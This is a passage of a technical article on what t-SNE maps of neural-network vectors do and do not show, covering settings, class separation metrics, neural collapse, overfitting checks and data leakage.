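The length of the phase mattered more. Their method, opt-SNE, monitors the mismatch during the run and ends exaggeration just after the point where the mismatch falls fastest. Combined with the n/α rule, this produced a clear map of 20 million cells in 770 iterations, only 73 of them exaggerated. Standard settings had failed to reveal the structure of the same data after 4,000 iterations. Once they had corrected this phase, changing the perplexity improved the map little further.

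Some researchers also keep a smaller exaggeration factor for the rest of the run. The openTSNE guide shows this for 1.3 million mouse brain cells, where a factor of 4 packed the clusters more densely and made the gaps between them easier to see, even though the vectors were the same. If a paper compares two networks by the gaps between their classes, both maps need the same exaggeration throughout. Otherwise, a higher factor may explain the wider gaps.

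Stopping too early also produces misleading shapes. Wattenberg and colleagues stopped runs on their two clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and the clusters sometimes looked like thin lines or single points. They recommend continuing until the layout is stable. This took no more than 5,000 steps in their small examples, but they warn that no fixed number suits every dataset. The opt-SNE method stops when an iteration reduces the mismatch by less than one part in 5,000. scikit-learn currently allows up to 1,000 iterations by default, while openTSNE's *sklearn* interface runs 250 with exaggeration and 500 without.

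### Starting positions and the random seed

When t-SNE starts from random positions, the random seed determines where each point begins. Reusing a seed with the same software and settings should reproduce the map, which is useful for checking someone's work but doesn't show whether other seeds would lead to the same conclusion.

Changing only the random seed can change a t-SNE map, and how much it changes can depend on the other settings. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop tangled in three dimensions, five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced an unbroken circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotation or reflection.

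The main alternative to a random start is to place each point at its first two PCA coordinates, scaled down so that all the points begin close together. PCA preserves the broad layout of the data, so large groups start in a sensible arrangement, and t-SNE then refines the local detail. Kobak and Berens tested this on 15,500 artificial points, which formed 15 groups within three larger classes. From a random start, t-SNE showed all 15 groups but placed the isolated ones almost arbitrarily. A PCA start preserved the broad arrangement much better and nearest neighbours equally well. They also mapped 23,822 cells from the mouse brain. The standard map intermixed clusters of excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and non-neural cells, and a PCA start improved their large-scale arrangement.

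*Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) introduces variants of t-SNE and compares several choices of starting positions on seven datasets. With random starts on one dataset, the main clusters remained recognisable under three seeds but changed places. A PCA start gave the same layout each time. The choice of start had little effect on the average silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares distances within clusters with distances to the nearest other cluster. The largest average change was about 0.0065, although some individual datasets changed more.

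A conclusion that depends on which groups are neighbours therefore needs checking with other seeds or a PCA start. Sherifi and colleagues drew such a conclusion from the contact between the CNV and drusen clusters.

Starting from PCA can misplace a rare group that is very different from the rest, because a few points contribute little to the first two PCA coordinates. In one of the datasets that Kobak and Berens mapped, small, very distinct groups of cells ended up in the middle of the map instead of at the edge.

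t-SNE can break up continuous data even with a PCA start. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, mapped 2,000 points spaced evenly along a straight line at a perplexity of 5. A random start and a PCA start both broke the line into many pieces, but the breaks fell in different places. With a square grid of 400 points at a perplexity of 4, two of nine random starts twisted the grid into two well-separated parts, and all nine showed smaller splits. These perplexities are at or just below the bottom of the usual range, so the examples probably overstate the problem for ordinary maps. But a disease that worsens gradually could produce a similar continuous band of vectors, and if t-SNE broke that band, the gap would look like a boundary between stages.

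The same experiment shows that choosing the run with the lowest mismatch can produce a less faithful map. With constant terms removed, the objective was −5.482 for the random start and −5.476 for the PCA start, where lower is better, yet the PCA map followed the line more faithfully. A perfectly straight line would have been the most accurate picture, but it scored far worse, at −1.123. In this case, bending and breaking the line lowered the objective, so a better search would not have solved the problem.

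Default settings have improved. In version 1.2, scikit-learn switched from random to PCA starts and adopted an automatic learning rate, replacing the fixed rate of 200 that its *sklearn.manifold.TSNE* documentation lists for older versions. openTSNE also uses PCA starts and an automatic rate. Its code divides the number of points, n, by the current exaggeration factor, or by 1 if there is none, so the rate rises from n/12 to n when a 12-fold early exaggeration ends. But the documentation for NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, still lists a random start and a rate of 200, together with an adaptive method for setting the rate. Readers of a paper that reports only "default settings" therefore can't tell which settings were used unless it also names the software and version.

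### Choosing settings without choosing the conclusion

Defenders of t-SNE reply that much of this variation comes from poor settings and is avoidable. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes settings that reveal different aspects of the data, such as perplexity, from technical settings that control the search for a layout. It recommends exploring the former and usually leaving the technical settings at their defaults. It also cites Kobak and Linderman (2021) on informative starting positions, which help the search avoid poor layouts. Belkina and colleagues found almost no variation between random seeds once they had tuned the learning rate and exaggeration.

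This works well for fragmented clusters and for clusters that change position between runs. It is less convincing for perplexity, because several values may be reasonable and no default suits every question. A stable map can still be inaccurate, since a PCA start can reproduce the same false split every time. Even with the same settings, a map may change when the data change very slightly.

Another problem is that researchers can see the maps before they decide which settings to report. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) contains an unusually open account of this. The researchers ran t-SNE three times and selected plots with a low mismatch and a high score for preserving neighbours, but also ones that were "visually appealing". They describe the procedure as standard practice. Selecting for visual appeal can bias the choice of map. De Bodt and colleagues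 cite research showing that people prefer eye-catching maps, and that class separation influences which maps catch the eye.

Some papers explicitly tune t-SNE to separate classes. *J-PLUS* (2026), which searches for unusual objects in an astronomical survey, chose a perplexity that favoured grouping objects with similar known classifications. This is reasonable when the aim is to find candidates for closer study, and the researchers checked the map against the objects' spectra. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compared perplexities of 30 and 50 and used silhouette scores to help choose between them. In both cases, the separation on the final map is weaker evidence than it would have been with settings fixed in advance, because the researchers selected for it.

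A simple precaution is to choose the settings before colouring the points by label. De Bodt and colleagues also advise researchers to say which settings they tried and to publish extra maps in a supplement. For a map of final-layer vectors, a useful set would include several perplexities, each with a few random starts and a PCA start. If a supposed disease subtype forms a separate cluster at a perplexity of 10 but merges with its neighbours at 30 and 50, readers need to see all three maps.

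## What separated classes in a map show

A single map of a trained network is not enough to establish that the network has learned its classes, though many researchers treat separate colours on a map as proof. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) maps the hidden layer of a small network that tells handwritten 4s from 9s, and takes the two distinct clusters as confirmation that the network "learned a powerful internal representation". *HyperPointFormer* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about a network that labels surfaces such as grass and bare earth, and rates it above a rival network partly because its clusters look clearer. Both conclusions may still be correct.

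### Separation, separability, accuracy and clusters

Class separation is the degree to which points with different labels occupy different regions of the map. It depends on the labels as well as the points, so colouring the same map by hospital instead of diagnosis can change it. It differs from linear separability, which is a property of the original vectors, and from accuracy, which measures the network's decisions. A cluster is a group of points that are closer to one another than to the rest, whatever their labels.

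Classes often do not match clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with six class labels but probably only three clusters, because some classes are mixed together. In an example from *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019), a single class splits into two dense regions.

Linear separability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the output layer's boundary may be in the wrong place. Separability is also easy to achieve with few points and many dimensions. In 256 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 257 points under any two-way labelling, even a random one, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane.

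### The neighbourhood hit

The neighbourhood hit measures class separation. For each point on the map, it calculates the share of the k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. The map's score is the average of these shares.

For example, with k = 6 on a map of cats and dogs, a cat deep inside the cat region has six cats around it and scores 6/6. A cat near the border has four cats and two dogs around it and scores 4/6. A dog inside the cat region has one dog and five cats around it and scores 1/6. The average of these three scores is 11/18, or about 61%.

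Whether 61% is good depends on the mix of classes. If the labels were scattered at random, the expected score would be roughly the sum of the squared class shares. That is 50% for two equally common classes, 10% for ten equally common classes, and 82% for two classes split 90/10.

The neighbourhood hit also does not measure the gaps between classes. Two classes that touch along a neat border score almost as well as two that are far apart. A class split into several compact groups can also score highly. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017), in *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, point out that the silhouette score can be poor in this situation even though the classes are easy to tell apart by eye.

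### Maps before and after training

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit to compare networks before and after training in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, the work described on Utrecht University's web page. They used three collections of small images: MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle).

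The researchers trained two types of network. The multilayer perceptron had four hidden layers of 1,000 units, each connected to every unit in the layer before. The convolutional network had four layers of sliding filters followed by two fully connected layers, the last with 512 units. For each collection, every map in the table shows the same 2,000 randomly chosen test images. The researchers used default t-SNE settings and k = 6. The accuracy figures are for the full test sets.

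| Images | Vectors on the map | Neighbourhood hit | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67% | 77.38% |
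| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

The researchers expected a map of the untrained MNIST network, whose weights were random, to separate the digits much less well than a map of the raw pixels, but its hit was only about five percentage points lower. Images of the same digit already resemble one another as pixels, and four layers of random weights preserved most of that resemblance. Someone who saw only the untrained network's map might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to distinguish the digits.

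The change from the untrained baseline is better evidence. Training raised the hit by about 15 points on MNIST and 46 points on SVHN, where the untrained network had separated the digits poorly. The perceptron also seems to have separated the house numbers in stages, since the hit was 14 points higher in its last hidden layer than in its first. The convolutional network was more accurate than the perceptron on the same images and also had a higher hit.

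Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. The CIFAR-10 map has a lower hit than the perceptron's SVHN map, even though the CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate.

Birchfield gives a smaller example of the baseline comparison, using only each point's nearest neighbour. On a map of cats and automobiles, the nearest neighbour had the same label for about 62% of points before training and 78% after. Birchfield describes the untrained map as having no visible structure, but 62% would be above chance if the two classes were equally common, so measuring the baseline is more useful than judging it by eye.

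### Measuring separation without a map

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, object to judging separation from t-SNE maps because the picture depends on the settings and is hard to compare between networks. Their alternative, the generalized discrimination value (GDV), uses the original vectors. It first rescales each of the D coordinates to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one half. It then calculates

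GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

The value is about 0 when the labels are shuffled and falls as the classes separate. In a demonstration with two Gaussian clouds, it is −0.14 when the clouds overlap and −0.72 when they are well separated. Dividing by √D makes layers of different widths comparable.

Perfect separation gives a GDV of −1 only when there are two classes, although Schilling and colleagues describe −1 as perfect separation. After rescaling, the average squared distance over all pairs of points is D/2. If ten equally large classes each shrank to a single point, distances within classes would be zero, and the average squared distance between points in different classes would be (D/2) × (10/9). The GDV could then be no lower than about −0.75. Values for tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not fully comparable.

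In perceptrons with 15 hidden layers, the rapid fall in GDV ended at about −0.4 for MNIST, −0.3 for a similar collection of clothing images and −0.1 for CIFAR-10. Lower values in the final layer went with higher test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, separation stayed the same or got worse over the first few layers before it started to improve.

### From separate colours to learned classes

The step from "the colours separate" to "the network learned the classes" relies on four premises:

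1. The colours also separate under other reasonable t-SNE settings and random seeds.
2. The final-layer vectors are separated too, not just the points on the map.
3. Training produced the separation.
4. The separation comes from features that define the classes, not from something that merely accompanies them in the data.

A conclusion about new cases also requires the classes to separate in held-out data.

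When classes separate in a t-SNE map, points of the same class are usually neighbours in the original vectors too. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so it is very unlikely to sort hundreds of points by class by chance. The width of the gaps is less reliable, because Bergam and colleagues prove that any well-clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with strongly separated clusters or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. "Clearer" clusters, as in the comparison in *HyperPointFormer*, are therefore weaker evidence than a higher neighbourhood hit.

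The untrained MNIST network shows that the premise about training can fail. *Multimodal Optical Feature Extraction with a Free-Space Photonic Extreme Learning Machine* (Kumari, Khisti and colleagues, 2026) provides a physical example. The device encodes each input in a laser beam, and a camera records the resulting light pattern as 4,096 numbers. Only the final linear layer, which comes after the camera, is trained. A map of the camera's numbers still shows clear groups of MNIST digits, and the linear layer classifies 96.56% of test digits correctly.

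Even a transformation that involves no training can improve class separation. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets, which made the GDV very slightly worse on average. But when they multiplied every coordinate by 10 and passed it through a fixed S-shaped curve, the GDV improved by an average of 0.031, from a starting average of −0.115.

Better class separation during training doesn't show that the network learned from the labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network on MNIST, which learns to model its inputs without seeing labels. The digit classes became steadily more separate over about 30 layers. Training had brought out groups already present in the images, and those groups happened to match the labels.

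The premise about features is the hardest to check from a map. Suppose one hospital supplied nearly all the scans of a disease and another nearly all the healthy ones. A network could then separate the two classes by recognising the scanner. The classes would separate on the map, an untrained network would probably separate them less well, and held-out scans from the same two hospitals would separate just as well. Colouring the points by hospital would reveal the problem, and the researcher could then check whether diseased and healthy scans from a single hospital still separate.

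Burhanudin, Maund and colleagues (2021), in *Light curve classification with recurrent neural networks for GOTO*, show how much such background information can help. Their networks sort objects seen by a telescope into variable stars, supernovae and active galactic nuclei (the bright centres of some galaxies). One version received only measurements of brightness over time, while another also received each object's position in the sky and distance from the nearest known galaxy.

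On maps of the last hidden layer, the classes were more clearly grouped when the network was given extra information, including position in the sky. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% for variable stars and from 70% to 84% for active galactic nuclei, but barely changed for supernovae. Position alone is a strong clue because most of the variable stars lay near the plane of the Milky Way, while the other two classes usually lay well away from it. Burhanudin and colleagues included position on purpose, and astronomers can reasonably use it to classify objects. The gain would be a problem if the aim were to learn what the brightness measurements reveal.

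### Separable classes that overlap on the map

A map can also fail to separate classes that are perfectly separable. Rauber, Falcão and Telea built an example from two parallel ten-dimensional hyperplanes, one for each class. The gap between the hyperplanes was small compared with the distances between neighbouring points on the same hyperplane. A linear classifier was 100% accurate on the test data, but one that labelled each point by its nearest neighbours was 51.20% accurate, little better than guessing. The t-SNE map showed the two classes thoroughly mixed.

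This happens because t-SNE uses Euclidean distance, which gives every direction equal weight. If the points vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the ten directions along the hyperplanes, the average squared distance between two points of the same class is 20. With a gap of 0.1 between the hyperplanes, the average for two points of different classes is 20.01. The affinities therefore barely depend on class, although a linear classifier can separate the classes using only the direction perpendicular to the hyperplanes.

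The output layer of a neural network ignores directions in the same way. Its choice between classes i and j depends on h only through (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h. Split each final-layer vector h into a part u, which lies in the directions spanned by these weight differences, and a remainder v at right angles to them. The squared distance between two vectors is then

‖h − h′‖² = ‖u − u′‖² + ‖v − v′‖²

Changing v adds the same amount to every class score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With K classes, u has at most K − 1 dimensions. In a network such as ED126-A, with four classes and 256 numbers in its final-layer vector, at least 253 dimensions do not affect the output, but they all count towards the distances t-SNE uses.

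Classes that a model can tell apart also look mixed on maps of real data. Kumari and colleagues used their optical device on recordings of spoken digits, and the linear layer reached 95.67% accuracy even though the digits looked blended on the map. Distances between the camera's vectors barely correlated with distances between the original recordings (0.07, compared with 0.55 for MNIST). *iGAiVA* (2024) describes two classes of IT support request that mix on a map although a trained model classifies them fairly well.

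In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) found a similar mismatch inside a CIFAR-10 network. By layer 18, a linear output layer trained on the activations could classify all its training images correctly, yet the map of that layer showed no separate groups. But test accuracy kept rising until layer 30, so some of the perfect training score probably came from overfitting, which weakens this evidence.

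These failures are likely to be milder in the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier. Cross-entropy training pushes the vectors apart along the directions that the output layer uses, so those directions make up more of the total distance. But the failures don't disappear. The CIFAR-10 map of Rauber, Fadel and colleagues had a hit of only 53.43%, although the network was about 79% accurate.

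### Maps as predictors of accuracy

Rauber, Falcão and Telea also tested whether they could use a map to predict how well a classifier would perform before building it. They mapped measured features of the data instead of final-layer vectors, then trained three standard types of classifier on the same features. The table gives the best test accuracy of the three and, for comparison, the hit that randomly scattered labels would produce.

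| Test data | Hit with random labels | Neighbourhood hit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon, artificial data, all 500 features | 50% | 50.97% | 66.17% |
| Madelon, 20 selected features | 50% | 74.15% | 88.92% |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | about 54% | 62.35% | 77.69% |
| Intestinal parasites and impurities | about 40% | 68.49% | 92.7% |
| Corel, ten types of photograph | 10% | 82.73% | 91.81% |

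Only 20 of the 500 features in the Madelon dataset carry information about the class, and the other 480 dominated the distances between points. After the researchers selected 20 features using only the training data, the classes separated on the map and accuracy rose sharply.

The skin lesion result of 77.69% is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "benign" would be right about 64% of the time. The map's modest hit was a correct sign of this weak result. The parasite map made the classes look harder to separate than they were. Impurities were spread over almost all of it, yet one classifier reached 92.7%. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which relies on distances as t-SNE does, reached only 82.29%.

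Rauber, Fadel and colleagues conclude that clear separation implies an easy classification task, but that a task may also be easy when separation is poor. This fits the results as long as "easy" refers to the labels and data at hand, because a confounder such as the scanner also makes a task easy.

In *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling*, Benato, Falcão and Telea (2023) had labels for only 1% of their parasite images. They made t-SNE maps of a network's vectors, spread the labels from the known points to unlabelled ones nearby, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. They report strong correlations among separation in the vectors, separation on the map and the classifier's accuracy.

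### Finding confusion zones and wrong labels

The best argument for these maps is that they help researchers find particular examples to inspect. Despite ED126-A's high overall accuracy, 285 of its 1,137 drusen predictions on the test set were wrong. Sherifi and colleagues could establish this without a map by using a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each label to scans of each true class. The matrix shows that 96 of the errors were normal scans and most of the others were the CNV scans mentioned earlier. It doesn't show whether those scans resemble one another, or which correctly classified scans they resemble.

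A map can have confusion zones, which are regions where points of several classes mix. On the CIFAR-10 map, most of the network's errors lay in one such zone near the centre. On both the training and test maps of the Corel photographs, four of the ten classes met in a confusion zone. Many of the classification errors on the test data fell within it.

Single misplaced points can also help explain a network's errors. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the SVHN training images on one map, and when Rauber, Fadel and colleagues looked at them, they found that one had the wrong label in the dataset. On the MNIST map, a 3 that the network had mistaken for a 5 lay beside the cluster of 5s, and the handwriting was ambiguous enough to explain the mistake.

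Hoyt and Owen found errors that a reader could easily miss by looking only at the gaps between clusters. In the network's output layer, which comes after the final-layer vectors, the ten CIFAR-10 classes formed well-separated clusters. But some cats sat at one end of the dog cluster, and the network had misclassified them with high confidence. One layer earlier, the cats and dogs were still closely connected. The clear gap in the output layer reflected the network's confidence in its predictions, including the wrong ones.

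A misplaced point may also be an error in the map. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues warn that an outlier can appear with one set of starting positions and not another. Rauber, Falcão and Telea examined a point on their parasite map that was surrounded by points of other classes. Its distances to the other points were unusually distorted, and two of the three classifiers labelled it correctly, which suggested that t-SNE had put it in the wrong place. But the third, a nearest-neighbour classifier, mislabelled it, so they could not tell whether the parasite itself was unusual.

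## Checking for overfitting with maps of training and held-out data

Researchers also look for overfitting by comparing a network's map of training data with its map of held-out data. Under a rule stated by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, if the classes separate very well on the training map but poorly on the held-out map, the network may generalise poorly, meaning that what it learned does not carry over to new examples. Overfitting is one possible cause. If the classes separate badly even on the training map, the network may be poorly trained. The rule has no numerical threshold for good or poor separation.

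### The house-number maps

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made both kinds of map for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. In the table, training accuracy was measured on only the images shown on the map, and test accuracy on the full test set.

| Measure | Perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood hit, training map | 71.43% | 93.83% |
| Neighbourhood hit, test map | 67% | 85.02% |
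| Gap in neighbourhood hit | 4.43 points | 8.81 points |
| Training accuracy | 81.65% | 99.9% |
| Test accuracy | 77.38% | 93.76% |
| Gap in accuracy | 4.27 points | 6.14 points |

The convolutional network has the wider gap both in the maps and in accuracy, so it overfits more by either measure. But it misclassifies only about 6% of the test images, compared with 23% for the perceptron. The perceptron's gap is small partly because it doesn't fit its training images well either. Choosing the network whose training and test maps are more similar would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

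The hits are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Each map shows about 2,000 images, and another random sample could easily change a hit by a percentage point. On MNIST, the perceptron was 99.15% accurate on the mapped test images but 98.52% on the full test set.

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues also found a possible sign of overfitting in two training images of the digit 7. The images resembled 1s and lay beside the cluster of 1s on the convolutional network's training map, but the network still classified them correctly. The researchers suggest that the last layer may have learned to work around these images' vectors, in which case the network might mistake similar new 7s for 1s.

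That is possible, but the two 7s could also lie safely on the correct side of the boundary in the directions the output layer uses, while resembling 1s in all the others. Testing the network on new 7s that look like 1s would be more informative than the map.

Some researchers reverse the rule and treat a close match between training and test data as a sign of good generalisation. *Explainable COVID-19 Detection Using Chest CT Scans and Deep Learning* describes networks that classify chest scans as COVID-19 or non-COVID-19. On one dataset, the training and test vectors formed two widely separated clusters, and the paper concludes that its models generalise well. This inference is riskier than the original rule because a network can fail on new patients in several ways that leave the maps looking alike.

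### What a training map shows on its own

A training map can look perfect even if the network has learned nothing that applies to new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing is right about 10% of the time.

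| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

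All three networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. A larger network reached a training accuracy of 95.20% on about a million photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, classical theory predicts that a model limited to simple rules would have made many errors on such training data.

Zhang and colleagues did not map their networks, but their result implies that the final-layer vectors of training data can be linearly separable even when the labels are meaningless. The output layer's boundaries are flat, so a network can reach 100% training accuracy only if its training vectors are linearly separable.

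Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, later showed that the vectors also form tight clusters when training continues after the training error has reached zero. They tested three types of network on seven image collections. The vectors of each class contracted towards their average, the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, and the angles between them became equal and as wide as possible. The output layer's weights for each class lined up with its class mean, and the network's decisions became the same as choosing the nearest class mean. They called this process neural collapse.

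With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches

−1 / (C − 1)

For four classes this is −1/3, an angle of about 109°, and the class means lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. On a t-SNE map of fully collapsed training vectors, each class would form a separate cluster. Every pair of class means is equally far apart, so which clusters were neighbours on the map would be meaningless.

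Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, and they listed better generalisation among its benefits. But collapse also happens when there is nothing to generalise. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), Zhu, Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. Networks that were wide enough reached zero training error, and their vectors collapsed. A map of such a network's training data would show ten well-separated clusters, each a random mixture of animals and vehicles.

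Their theory explains why the content of the images matters so little. They assumed that a network is flexible enough to put each training vector anywhere, and that training penalises large weights and vectors. They proved that, with equally large classes and enough dimensions, every best solution is collapsed. The proof uses the labels but not the images. They also trained the same type of network on true labels with three optimisation methods. All three versions collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes more generally that collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalises.

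Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse separately on training and test data. They calculated

V = (average squared distance of vectors from their class mean) / (average squared distance of class means from the overall mean)

which is zero for complete collapse. On CIFAR-10, V approached zero for the training images of a standard network, ResNet-18, but not for the test images. The test vectors remained much more spread out than the training vectors in every combination of network and dataset they tried. One was ResNet-18 on MNIST, a combination that reached 99.60% test accuracy in the experiments of Zhu, Ding and colleagues. After long training, then, a test map with looser classes than the training map is normal even for an excellent network.

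Tighter training clusters can accompany worse generalisation. Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images in steps from 12,500 to 50,000. As the training set grew, the training vectors spread out more, the test vectors spread out less, and the network generalised better. They stopped each run at the same very low training error, and they expect that with unlimited training the training vectors would collapse completely at every training-set size.

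Galanti and colleagues found that collapse does extend to test data, according to *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023). Much of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Hui and colleagues use the term only if the spread falls to zero as training continues on a fixed number of examples, and they argue that Galanti's results don't meet this condition.

Yang and colleagues also found that collapsed training vectors keep some of the structure of the images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five new labels. The vectors collapsed into five clusters, but a t-SNE map of each cluster still separated its two original classes. t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to the local density, so it can magnify the very small spread that remains within a cluster.

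In more recent experiments, collapse and generalisation did not always occur together. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later. They trained a small network on modular arithmetic, and its vectors began to cluster by class during memorisation. A map of the training data could therefore have shown classes forming while the network still failed on held-out examples. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that prevented collapse, and these generalised as well as networks trained without it. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) used a similar penalty and reports that a different measure, based on the network's class scores, tracks generalisation with or without collapse.

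### From a gap between maps to overfitting

A test map is therefore essential, but a difference between the training and test maps indicates overfitting only if the vectors themselves also differ, and only if that difference comes from how the network fitted its training examples.

Sample size alone can make two maps differ. Suppose two classes fill the two halves of a square map evenly and meet along a straight border. Only points near the border have neighbours from the other class, and this strip narrows as the points get denser. With k = 6, the neighbourhood hit is about 99% for 2,000 points and 96% for 200. The classes would therefore look less well separated in a small test set than in a large training set, even if the network treated both sets the same way.

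A difference in class balance can hide a gap between the training and test maps. Developers sometimes balance the classes in the training set but not in the test set. Imbalance raises the neighborhood hit that even randomly scattered labels would get, so the test map can score well without separating the classes well. For a fair comparison, both maps need the same number of images from each class and the same t-SNE settings. Mapping two different random samples of the training data also helps, because any gap between those maps can't be due to overfitting.

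A real difference between the vectors may also have a cause other than overfitting. Suppose the training scans come from one hospital and the test scans from another, which has a different scanner and older patients. The classes may separate less well on the test map because the scans differ, even if the network performs as well on new patients from the first hospital as on its training patients. Held-out scans from the first hospital can help identify the cause. If the classes separate poorly only in the second hospital's scans, the likely cause is a shift between hospitals. If they also separate poorly in the first hospital's held-out scans, overfitting is more likely.

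Some shifts don't show up on separate maps. t-SNE uses only the distances between vectors, so adding the same vector to every test vector leaves the test map unchanged, but the output layer's boundaries stay where they were. For example, healthy scans might lie at −1 and diseased scans at +1 along the direction that the output layer uses, with the boundary at 0. If the second scanner adds 3 to every value, healthy scans move to 2 and diseased scans to 4. The network now labels every scan as diseased, although the two classes are still perfectly separated on the test map.

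Han and colleagues describe a related case where a network collapses its training data perfectly but sends test examples to the wrong class means. If it swapped two classes completely, the test map would still separate them perfectly, even though test accuracy on those classes would be zero.

Splitting scans by image instead of by patient, as Sherifi and colleagues did, can hide overfitting in both maps and accuracy figures. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* measured the effect on accuracy in networks that detect Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from slices of brain scans. Splitting by slice instead of by person raised test accuracy by 25% to 55%, depending on the dataset.

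The researchers then assigned random labels to the people. When they split the data by person, the networks were right 50% of the time, as expected, but when they split it by slice, accuracy rose to 95%. Random labels in Zhang's experiment had led to test accuracy at the level of guessing. The networks appeared to succeed with the split by slice probably because they could recognise slices from people they had already seen. A map of the test slices would probably have separated the two random labels well.

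Such splits may be common in medical research. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed represented scans as slices or patches, and that few of those that did so with convolutional networks reported splitting the data by person. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split a well-known collection of 27,558 blood cells by cell, although the cells come from only about 200 patient slides and every filename identifies the slide.

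Some datasets make a proper split impossible. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* uses brain slices with no patient identifiers. To estimate the overlap, the researchers shrank the slices to 32 × 32 pixels and compared each test slice with every training slice. Of the 960 test slices, 874 (91%) had a training match with a similarity of at least 0.99 out of 1. But every test slice had a match of at least 0.95, so some of the similarity may exist only because brains look alike at such a low resolution. The researchers treat their accuracy figures as an upper bound.

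### Separate maps and joint maps

A joint map plots training and test vectors from a single run of t-SNE, with a different symbol for each set. *Classification of breast cancer histology images using Convolutional Neural Networks* shows training and test patches of breast tissue this way.

The positions on two separate maps do not correspond, so readers can only compare overall features such as the neighbourhood hit. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues compared vectors from different stages of training and found that aligning the maps afterwards does not solve this problem. t-SNE often moves whole clusters after a small change in the data, and no rotation or shift of the map can undo that. They also tried starting each map from the finished positions of the previous one, but this biased the comparison in favour of the later maps. They finally mapped the vectors from all the stages together.

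A joint map can reveal the shift between hospitals described above. If the shift is large, the second hospital's scans will probably form separate clusters or appear beside training scans of the wrong class. A researcher can also use a joint map to calculate a more direct score, the share of each test point's nearest training points that have the same label.

Joint maps can also make test data look better than they are, especially after neural collapse. Suppose all the training vectors of a class lie almost exactly at the class mean, and each test vector lies at a distance of 1 from it in a different direction. In a space with many dimensions, two of these test vectors are typically about 1.4 apart, so each is closer to the training vectors than to the other test vectors, and t-SNE places it with the training cluster. The test vectors may look more tightly grouped than they would on their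 own map, so making both maps is useful.

A researcher can also build the map from training data alone and add the test points afterwards, but this may place unfamiliar scans in familiar groups. Hoyt and Owen point out that PCA is more convenient here. It can calculate its axes from the training data and then project the test data onto them without moving any training points. But many classes may overlap on two PCA axes.

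### What the maps add to the usual measures

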